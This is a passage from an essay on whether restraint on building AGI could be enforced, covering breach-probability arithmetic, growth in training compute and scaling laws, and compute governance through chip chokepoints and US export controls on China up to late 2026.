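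Bostrom asked what would happen to a civilisation that discovered these "easy nukes". Most people would never use one, but among billions there are always some who would, out of hatred, madness or a wish to blackmail others, and a world policed as ours is could not catch them all in time. He concluded that such a technology would very probably devastate civilisation unless governments became far better at preventing crimes. To illustrate this, he described a device that everybody would have to wear, with cameras and microphones that let the authorities watch for anyone starting to build a bomb. He knew how dangerous such a system could be in the wrong hands.

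The thought experiment isn't about AI, and unlike Bostrom's bombers, hardly any of the people who might build AGI want a catastrophe. They may expect to cure diseases or get rich, but they could still cause a catastrophe by being wrong about the danger. This makes the problem worse, because mistaken optimists are more common than murderers. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg have described a related problem called the unilateralist's curse. If many people can each take a risky step alone, and each honestly estimates the risk, whoever underestimates it most tends to take the step.

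Bostrom's example also shows that a government could in principle stop hidden builders by watching everyone all the time. So the pessimists' claim that restraint was unenforceable is best read as meaning that enforcement would take away more freedom than people would accept, or require more cooperation than states could achieve. The amount of compute AGI needs matters because it determines how many people someone would have to watch.

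### How the number of actors matters

Suppose that N actors could each build a dangerous AI, that all have promised not to, and that each breaks the promise in a given year with probability p. The chance that one actor keeps the promise is 1 − p. If the actors decide independently, the chance that all of them keep it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one breach is

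1 − (1 − p)^N

If five actors each have an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 10%. With ten thousand actors at 0.01% each, it is about 63%. Each member of the larger group is only 1/200th as likely to commit a breach, yet the group as a whole is more than six times as likely to produce one.

Now suppose that inspectors catch some of the breaches in time, and let d be the share they catch. An actor then has to break the promise and escape detection, so p(1 − d) takes the place of p in the formula. These are the results without any inspectors and with inspectors who catch 90%:

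| Actors | Yearly chance that each breaks the promise | Breaches caught in time | Chance of an uncaught breach in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | none | 10% | 64% |
| 5 | 2% | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | none | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 90% | 10% | 63% |

As long as the risks are small, the overall risk depends almost entirely on N × p × (1 − d), where N is the number of actors, p is the chance that each attempts a breach, and d is the chance that a breach is caught. Catching nine breaches in ten therefore helps as much as cutting the number of actors to a tenth, and ten thousand actors under good inspection are about as safe as five under none. Inspection should help further by discouraging people from trying. The basement scenario was so alarming because it combined a large number of actors with almost no chance of catching them.

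Even for the small group, the risk is high over ten years. To keep the risk over a century below 10% without any detection, each of the five actors could pose a yearly risk of only about 1 in 5,000, and each of the ten thousand only about 1 in 10 million. Yudkowsky made a similar point about every risk to the species, arguing that even fairly good odds run out eventually. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided nuclear war for decades, but with close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis. A temporary halt would have far fewer chances to fail.

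The assumption that actors decide independently isn't realistic. If a shared cause made all of them keep the promise or all of them break it, the chance of a breach would be p, which is 0.01% for the large group. Shared causes can therefore make a large group much safer than the formula predicts. But actors also react to one another, which changes p. Suppose a rumour of cheating reaches the five actors, and each becomes 30% likely to break the promise for fear of falling behind. The chance of at least one breach that year rises from 10% to 83%. Five rivals who watch each other nervously may be more dangerous than the formula predicts, unless they can check that the rumour is false.

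N is also hard to define before anyone has built AGI. Byrnes's tens of thousands of capable actors appear only after the method is known. Until then, N would have to count everyone who might find it, and nobody can list them. McGinnis made this point about Joy's oath, arguing that even willing scientists would struggle to keep it because they can't predict which discoveries will advance AI. The calculation therefore fits later builders better than the first. Authorities trying to stop the first builder don't know whom to watch or what to forbid.

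### Reasons that never depended on low compute

Rivalry between states is the most obvious other reason for pessimism about coordination. McGinnis argued that if the United States gave up AI, hostile countries would have more reason to develop it. He noted that the American military had gone from ten Predator drones in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007, and expected robots to do most of the fighting within about 25 years. A general who believes this will want AI regardless of how much compute it needs.

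Profit has a similar effect. McGinnis expected scientists to disregard Joy's oath because private industry would pay them well for advances, and he thought AI's many lucrative uses made it harder to ban than nuclear research. Expensive compute keeps small firms out, but it can strengthen the profit motive of large firms because they have to earn back what they spent.

People also disagree about whether there is anything to restrain, which makes it harder for governments to agree on a treaty. McGinnis expected many scientists to refuse the oath because they didn't accept Joy's projections, and he doubted them himself. He thought the fears of uncontrollable AI and robot armies were overblown. He conceded that an AI might be indifferent to human welfare, but he thought indifference was "much more easily cured" than malevolence, since programmers could tell the AI to take human values into account.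 He recommended a modest programme of government grants for friendly AI, to be expanded if it showed results. Yudkowsky, whose institute McGinnis cites on how to make AI friendly, thought that an indifferent AI would kill everyone and that curing the indifference was the hardest part of the problem.

All three reasons would remain if AGI needed a hundred thousand chips, but they aren't wholly separate from the question of compute. Two rival governments might each be willing to stop if they could be sure that the other had stopped. When the work is invisible, neither can be sure, so the cautious choice for both is to continue. When AGI needs a lot of compute, the projects are visible and the governments can reassure each other, so the same rivalry does less harm to an agreement.

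Most of McGinnis's case therefore holds even if a small team couldn't build AGI with little compute. Defence needs, private rewards and scientific disagreement would still make relinquishment unlikely, though a government that wanted a ban could expect to enforce it on its own residents. Yudkowsky relied more on low compute, using it to argue that even a world that mostly wanted to stop would fail. A frightening accident or a good bargain can change what governments want, but it wouldn't have helped them find a few people with ordinary computers. Anyone who believed such a group could build AGI therefore had little reason to spend years persuading governments.

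## How much compute and how many people have the leading systems taken?

For a few years after 2012, AI research seemed to favour small teams. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) presented AlexNet, which the three of them had trained on two gaming cards. It had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.3 million photographs to sort pictures into a thousand categories. None of its five best guesses was right 18.9% of the time, a considerably lower error rate than that of any earlier program.

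OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis that people usually call "AI and Compute", works out what this took. The training lasted five or six days, and OpenAI assumed that the cards ran at a third of their peak speed:

2 cards × 1.58e12 FLOP/s × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5e17 FLOP

A modern gaming card, at 1e14 FLOP/s, could do the same work in under an hour and a half. But OpenAI also found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Chips got faster, but most of the growth came because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and their employers were willing to pay for them.

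Even so, OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost only a few million dollars, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, warned that growth at this rate would soon become unaffordable, and growth did slow. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5e23 FLOP. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took only about twice that, while the earlier trend would have implied several hundred times as much. In the first few years of growth, the largest training runs had gone from using one or two graphics cards to using roughly what a research laboratory could pay for, and further growth needed much richer backers.

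### OpenAI looks for billions

When OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, two of its founders planned to raise $100 million, the sum Yudkowsky had used in 2008 as his example of funding that is hard to get. OpenAI (2024) wrote that in early 2017 its leaders tried to calculate how much compute AGI might need, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. In December 2018 Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left, told them that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough.

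OpenAI published this history in reply to a lawsuit from Musk, so it had a reason to stress how badly it had needed a for-profit company. But it had made a similar case in public before the dispute. When OpenAI (2019) announced the new company, which capped what investors could earn, it had about 100 employees and expected to invest billions in computing, supercomputers and staff. Microsoft put in $1 billion that year, which Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Stanford students that he didn't care whether OpenAI spent $500 million a year or $50 billion, as long as it could pay the bills on the way to AGI, according to Fortune (2024).

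Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on machines that learn by trial and error, offered a general explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued that for seventy years researchers had tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, that this helped at first and then stopped helping, and that each time a more general method won by using far more computation. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people play. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods had already beaten programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

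Sutton thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complex and that researchers should build in only general methods for learning them. That fits Yudkowsky's short recipe, but not his expectation that AI would need little hardware. Sutton credited the success of these methods to the falling price of computation. If he was right, a team with a small budget could use the same method once computation became cheaper, but anyone willing to pay the higher price now would get there first.

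### What a scaling law predicts

Investors need some idea of what a training run will achieve before they spend billions on it, and scaling laws provided one. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of training data or the training compute. For language models, the usual measure of performance is the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next in a text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

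Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that when they divided the compute C well between model size and data, the loss L followed

L = (3.1e8 ÷ C)^0.05

where C is in petaflop/s-days. One of these is 8.64e19 FLOP, or about ten days' work for the gaming card. With one petaflop/s-day the formula gives a loss of 2.66, which means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 7%. With a thousand, the loss is 1.88 and the probability about 15%. Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

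These are poor returns, but they were regular over many orders of magnitude, so a company could train small models cheaply and use them to estimate how well a large one would perform. The shape of the network mattered little. Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 and lose only a few percent in performance. A small team therefore had little to gain from rearranging the same kind of network in the hope of beating a larger team.

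Kaplan and colleagues fitted their scaling law to one family of networks learning from one kind of text, so it does not show how much compute a different learning algorithm would need. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because the slope differs between kinds of experiment. The formula Kaplan and colleagues found predicts loss, and nobody knows what loss, if any, corresponds to AGI.

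### Six operations per parameter per token

Compute for training a language model follows a simple rule:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much work, or four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, uses this method to get 3.14e23 FLOP from about 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

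The rule leaves open how to divide a given amount of compute between model size (N) and training data (D). Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of it for size. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times the data. Most developers did roughly that, training ever larger models on about the same 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models to check this advice. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

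They then tested this on a large scale. Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory, DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters. With the same compute they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters and over four times as much data:

6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens ≈ 5.9e23 FLOP

Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on a broad set of exam-style tests, against 60% for Gopher. Its score also beat the 63.4% that skilled forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023. So the industry had been wasting a good deal of its compute, and a better understanding of training produced a better model with no extra compute. This is the kind of gain Yudkowsky expected from insight, but using it to train a model of that size still took about 190 card-years of compute.

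Others have since confirmed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), though the best ratio depends on the quality of the data. Developers now often choose to train a smaller model on more data than that ratio implies, because a small model is cheaper to run. Qwen3-4B, an open model, has only 4 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses 6ND to estimate that the model's training took 8.6e23 FLOP, more than Chinchilla's. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only those parameters.

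The next table compares the compute used for the main systems. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the figure for PaLM, a Google model, and Epoch AI estimated the figure for GPT-4. The last line is twenty times GPT-4's compute, because Lee estimated in 2025 that the largest data centre could do more than twenty runs of that size a month.

| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one card at 1e14 FLOP/s |
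|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5e17 | 1.4 hours |
| First Transformer | 2017 | 8e18 | 21 hours |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | about 1.5e23 | 50 years |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1e23 | 100 years |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 5.9e23 | 190 years |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5e24 | 800 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | 6,700 years |
| One month at the largest site | 2025 | over 4e26 | over 130,000 years |

The last line shows what was possible, but no company has said it spent a month at such a site training one model. The makers of the leading closed models don't publish N and D, so outsiders can only estimate the training compute. Electricity use also shows the change. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) estimates that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, which a data centre drawing one gigawatt would use in 77 minutes.

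### Few authors, many chips

Team sizes have grown much less than compute. The AlexNet paper had three authors and the GPT-3 paper had 31, a roughly tenfold increase, while compute rose more than 600,000-fold. The Chinchilla paper had 22 authors. With Microsoft paying for the computers, an organisation of roughly a hundred people was enough to reach the frontier in 2019.

Lists of authors leave out many people, including those who design the chips, build the data centres and write the software that everyone uses. Even within a laboratory, training at this scale takes a wider range of skills than AlexNet did. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the organisers' summary of a workshop on GPT-3, reports that one participant compared such models to experiments at large particle accelerators, because separate teams had to run the machines,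 develop the algorithms and look for problems in the model. The leading companies now employ thousands of people, though many of these employees sell and support products.

The old assumption was badly wrong that frontier AI would need little compute, but more accurate, at least until 2020, that a few people could supply the decisive knowledge. Those people still had to work for someone with a great deal of money. According to *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a talk published by Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, STVP, the great majority of what AI start-ups raise goes to the companies that rent them computers.

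### When can money buy AGI?

Money helps only if there is something useful to spend it on. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas asked how one could tell when more money would speed up work on AGI. They say a problem has a small surface area if progress depends on one deep insight after another, so hiring more people hardly speeds it up. The United States could have spent 40% of its national income on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew yet which tasks to pay for. As theory improves, the problem breaks up into parts that separate teams can solve at the same time. Eventually it reaches a stage that Levin and Maas call the runway, when a huge engineering project could finish the job within a few years.

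They considered three possibilities. They thought it most likely that the field was still approaching the runway. It might already be on the runway, if existing methods needed only more compute, data and parameters. Or there might be no runway, because one last discovery, needing almost no resources to implement, would turn existing technology into AGI. This third possibility is very close to the basement scenario, and they thought it would be surprising because the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the sequencing of the human genome had all required large-scale engineering.

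This argument is weaker than it looks because it draws its precedents only from very large projects. Including public-key cryptography, which a few researchers worked out in the 1970s without any large machine, would have made the record mixed. The better evidence for the argument was how funders were spending their money. In 2020, no AI laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent over $10 billion a year on research. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million, less than the combined price of one F-35 fighter's missiles and its pilot's helmet.

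By that test, much has changed. Levin and Maas calculated that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year, which they thought was effectively beyond private companies. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that it would spend about that much on AI data centres in one financial year. Another of their signals was a formula relating resources to results. Scaling laws relate resources to a model's loss, but they don't show what it would take to reach AGI.

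Investors may be wrong. The American military spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what Levin and Maas regard as an attempt at AGI, which came decades too early. Data centres also earn money from customers long before anyone builds AGI, whereas the Manhattan Project had only one product. Today's spending is good evidence that compute produces useful AI, but weaker evidence that it will produce AGI.

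Levin and Maas also saw the runway as a danger to restraint. While nobody knows how to build AGI, governments give up little by cooperating. Once a government sees that it could build AGI by spending enough money, it will suspect that its rivals see this too, and may start a project just to avoid losing. So discovering that AGI takes enormous resources would leave fewer builders to watch but give each of them a stronger reason to race.

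### Anchors in biology

If the present approach does lead to AGI, one milestone for the compute required is the amount needed to run a human brain for 18 years, which Ryan Carey suggested and *On AI and Compute* discusses. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, later made a much more elaborate estimate in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

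Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020, and based her estimate on several biological quantities. The lowest was the computation that one brain does while a person grows up, about 1e24 FLOP. The highest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 1e41. She put most of the weight in between, on networks that would run at about the brain's speed but learn as slowly as the networks of 2020. Then she assumed that methods would improve, chips would get cheaper and budgets would grow, and estimated roughly even odds that somebody could afford the training by 2050.

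Yudkowsky replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that AGI need not take the amount of compute that any of these anchors imply. He argued that a machine that does the brain's job by a different method will use a different amount of compute, just as it will use a different amount of power, and nobody would predict when AGI will arrive from the date when computers could draw as much power as the brain. He also expected researchers to find new methods before they reached AGI, so an estimate of the compute needed with 2020 methods would describe a project that nobody was going to carry out.

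He was right that the anchors are a poor guide to the date. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as the lowest anchor and did not produce an AGI, while no foreseeable computer could reach the highest. But his objection doesn't support a low estimate. If we can't infer much from biology about how much compute the actual route to AGI will take, then the brain's efficiency is also a weak reason to expect the first builder to need only a few GPUs.

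In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky telling the researcher Richard Ngo that he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI onto a home computer from 1995. He had named almost the same machine in 2008, but now he added that he didn't know whether getting close to this would take a hundred years or a thousand. A limit that far off doesn't affect who builds AGI first.

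Byrnes mentions a puzzle that keeps the question open. The ratio of the compute needed to train a mind to the compute needed to run it is about ten million times lower when estimated from brains than when extrapolated from language models, and he has no great explanation for the difference. To give some idea of it, Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 11,000 years to read at four tokens a second without sleeping. Children learn to talk and reason from vastly less, though nobody knows how much compute their way of learning would take on a chip.

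### Is it cheap to find the idea?

OpenAI's 2018 analysis lists important results that took little compute. Training the first Transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, which is less than a day on a modern gaming card. The same card could run the experiments behind Adam in ten minutes or less. Most developers went on to use Adam to adjust their networks' parameters. The variational auto-encoder, an idea from 2013, would take the card at most about five seconds.

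These numbers seem to strongly support the small-team assumption, but they leave out failed runs and the work of the many people who tried other approaches. The Transformer also came from Google, which could quickly try it on larger problems. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* reports that the Transformer outperformed a leading translation system from three years earlier while using 61 times less compute. Developers used this saving to train larger models rather than to reduce their compute use.

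Small experiments can also mislead. Many of the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained had fewer than 100 million parameters, and they used the same training schedule for long and short runs. Hoffmann and colleagues think this schedule contributed to the advice to favour model size over data, which the industry followed for about two years. They needed hundreds of runs to correct it. The largest runs in one of their three methods used about 3e21 FLOP each, or a year on one gaming card. A small company could have paid for such a study, but a hobbyist couldn't, and the convincing test was training Chinchilla itself, which took far more compute.

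Experiments have become a major expense for the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and unreleased models, and only a minority on the final training of the models it released. A follower that knew exactly what to do could avoid using much of the compute that went into experiments.

But much of this spending goes to improving methods that are already good. An improvement of a few percent may show up only in a large and expensive run, whereas a learning algorithm that needed a thousandth of the compute would presumably show its advantage on a small machine. Byrnes argues that a start-up or university group might well find such an algorithm, since people tinker far more on small clusters than on giant ones.

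That tinkering is also some evidence against him. University researchers can't afford the expensive route, so they have had every reason to look for a cheap one. Thousands of them have looked for more than a decade without matching the leading systems from scratch. Their failure makes a cheap route less likely, though how much less depends on how many of them were looking in the right place. After AlexNet, most of the field worked on neural networks that improve with scale. The table gives the costs of that approach, which show that the only route to have worked so far was expensive. An inspector who watched only large computers would have anticipated GPT-4 but would have had no reason to notice the first Transformer.

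## Do chips give governments something to enforce against?

Berglas (2008) thought a small team could finish AGI but that restraint was still possible. His online essay *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, which he was still revising in 2012, argued that once the field got close, a few clever programmers anywhere in the world could complete an AI, and that stopping them would be like trying to stop the spread of knowledge. But they would need fast computers, and nobody can make a processor in a garage, because it takes ultra-pure silicon, extremely precise machinery and large teams with many specialities. He therefore proposed a moratorium on faster chips to deprive any AI of computing power.

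Berglas compared chips to nuclear fuel, as Yudkowsky did, but drew the opposite lesson. He thought we are still alive because plutonium is so hard to make. Yudkowsky thought the world already had too much of the fuel for AI, since it was in everyone's phones and dishwashers. Berglas disagreed, but admitted that existing machines might be enough, especially if someone combined them. Ideally, he wanted to destroy them and go back to computers about as powerful as those of 1990, which had run word processors well.

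He estimated, from the share of the brain that handles speech, that a computer ten thousand times faster than a desktop would match a human brain. Desktops of the time did several billion operations a second, so his estimate comes to tens of trillions a second, which one modern gaming card exceeds. If AGI needs so little compute, his moratorium would now come too late.

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern made a similar proposal, mainly to delay brain emulation, which clearly needs enormous computing power. Moore's law is the long-running trend towards more transistors on each chip, and it continues only if companies keep building more advanced chip factories, or fabs. Fabs are expensive, and Gwern argued that states could shut them down but terrorists could not. Global regulation of fabs could therefore delay emulation.

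### What chips have that ideas lack

Berglas and Gwern wanted to hold back chips in general. Compute governance, in which governments monitor or limit AI development through chips and data centres, usually has a narrower target. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and 17 co-authors make the main case for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and concentrating on the very large clusters that train the leading models. They argue that compute can be detected and measured, that people can be denied access to it, and that its supply chain is highly concentrated.

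Developers who need large numbers of chips can be detected, contrary to the old claim that the builders of AGI would leave no visible trace. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that many leading developers bought in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The data centre around such a cluster can be as large as several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its owner needs permits and a supply of power. By one estimate that Sastry and his co-authors cite, the world had only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts in 2023. Scherer had complained in 2016 that an inspector of AI research would have no obvious place to visit, but for AI that needs data centres this large, an inspector would now have a fairly short list of places.

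An inspector who finds a data centre still doesn't know what its computers are doing. Most data centres mix AI with other work, and the owner's records, which could help an inspector tell the two apart, contain customers' secrets. A government might also hide a cluster underground or inside a factory, though nobody is known to have done this with an AI supercomputer. If developers learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites, each site will be harder to notice.

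The conclusion that nobody could enforce restraint depends partly on whether people can be denied access to what they need to build AGI. Whoever has the chips can disconnect a user or refuse to rent to them, and while one customer is using a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. An algorithm is harder to control because anyone who has read it can pass it on with almost no effort. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

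Because compute can be measured, a government can also write a rule clear enough that people know whether they are breaking it. A limit on chips doesn't require anyone to predict which discoveries will advance AI, which was the flaw McGinnis found in Joy's oath. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they calculate, how much memory they have and how quickly they exchange data. Governments have no comparable way to measure a country's AI talent, and a free society would be wrong to ration talent as it might ration chips.

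The concentrated chip supply chain also weakens the claim about small teams. A small team may well find the decisive idea, but very few companies can make the chips it runs on. If the idea needs a large cluster, those companies and their governments can influence who uses it.

All four properties help only if the dangerous project needs a large number of special chips, so they are no evidence against the claim that AGI needs little compute. Sastry and his co-authors focus on deep learning, the kind of AI behind today's leading systems. They admit that this biases their analysis towards concluding that compute is important, because deep learning uses far more of it than some other methods do. They defend the choice because deep learning dominates the field. That is reasonable for present-day policy, but if Byrnes is right that AGI takes about 2e22 FLOP, none of the four properties would help.

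Compute gives governments a good way to control a model while someone is training it, but the finished model is a file, which is almost as hard to control as an idea. A copy runs on relatively few chips, and a hacker or an insider can steal the weights even if the owner never published them. Sastry and his co-authors conclude that rules about how people use AI can't prevent the worst harms unless governments also regulate how companies develop it.

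### From the lithography machine to the cloud

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain run by so few firms that whoever controls them controls the product. The narrowest one for AI chips is lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce it. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think chipmakers could make high-end chips without EUV, but much less efficiently.

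China is trying to build the older kind of lithography machine, which uses deep ultraviolet light. According to 田's *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」*, a Taiwanese survey of the Chinese technology company Huawei's plans, a start-up backed by Huawei has finished the first advanced Chinese prototype. Industry analysts think that even this older technology will take several more years to reach ASML's standard of mass production.

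Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making other companies' chips at 10 nanometres and below, then the most advanced sizes, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC makes the H200, an Nvidia chip at the centre of recent disputes over exports to China. American export controls keep Huawei from using TSMC's advanced processes.

An AI processor also needs stacks of very fast memory beside it. Three companies make almost all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Memory limits Chinese production as well. 田 reports that Huawei's Xu Zhijun said memory chips, AI chips and optical parts are in severely short supply in China.

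Chip design is easier to enter, because a designer can pay another company to make the chips. Estimates from 2021 to 2023 put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%, but large cloud companies now design their own AI chips. Huawei's executives say that its Ascend chips have overtaken Nvidia's in China. At the end of the supply chain, a few large cloud companies own much of the computing capacity and rent it out. They can see who rents it, which a lithography company can't, but a customer can rent from a data centre in almost any country.

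Control is therefore easiest at the stages furthest from training. A government that controlled ASML and TSMC would know roughly how many advanced chips the world was getting, but not what anyone did with them. Cloud companies know much more about how the chips are used, but there are more of these companies and they are easier to replace. The early stages also take years to expand, so a country that loses its supply can't quickly make up for it. But controls on new chips don't affect those already sold, which was also Berglas's problem.

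### Four years of export controls

The United States has tested chip controls on China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* traces the controls to October 2022, when Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A year later it tightened the rules because Nvidia and other companies had designed chips that fell just below the limits. It also extended the rules to countries in the Middle East and to the foreign operations of Chinese companies.

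In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but didn't formally replace it until November 2026. Meanwhile, companies in Singapore and elsewhere bought large numbers of chips without a licence, and Chinese developers could rent time on them to train their models without the chips entering China.

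Washington also loosened the limits on direct sales. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and those that passed through the United States faced a 25% tariff. Reuters reported that between December and May the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

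China's own government then held the chips back. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* describes companies that had American permission to buy H200s in May 2026 but pulled out after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to buy domestic chips and was reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Nvidia stopped the shipments that month without giving a reason, after selling $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the previous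 quarter.

Other chips reached China illegally. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Such schemes send servers through intermediary companies in third countries. Nvidia has developed optional software that could show which country a chip is working in, but it has opposed the Chip Security Act, a proposed law that would make such checks compulsory. Nobody outside the trade can say with much confidence how many chips were smuggled, because court cases don't cover the shipments that went undetected.

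### What can 750 chips do?

In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau tried to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting computing power from data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to such a company.

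The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is roughly 760 H100s. TechCrunch put it at 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

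We can estimate what that many chips could train by assuming that each has a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s and that training uses 40% of it. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same peak speed, so the same assumption works for both.

| Number of chips | What the number refers to | Byrnes's AGI (2e22 FLOP) | GPT-4 (2.1e25 FLOP) | A run of 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | the limit for renting abroad | 19 hours | 2.2 years | 11 years |
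| 10,000 | H200s that several Chinese companies each received | 1.4 hours | 2 months | 9.5 months |
| 600,000 | H200s waiting in Hong Kong | under 2 minutes | 1 day | 5 days |

The last row is arithmetic rather than a forecast, because building one working cluster from 600,000 chips in storage would take a long time. But the limit seems well chosen for its purpose. A company that stayed below it would need more than two years to repeat a training run from 2022. Renting from several data centres would not avoid the limit, because the rule adds their capacity together if they share a workload, as they would in a single large run. The limit would not prevent the kind of AGI that Byrnes expects, which 750 chips could train in less than a day.

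It is unclear whether the rule will survive. The department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had also supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Although the new rule extends the government's control over computers, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule drops the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting the model weights those computers produce.

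### What happened to Chinese developers?

The controls have made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers but have not stopped them. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mainly to run them, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand and has raised prices by 60% for the type DeepSeek plans to install, citing a component shortage.

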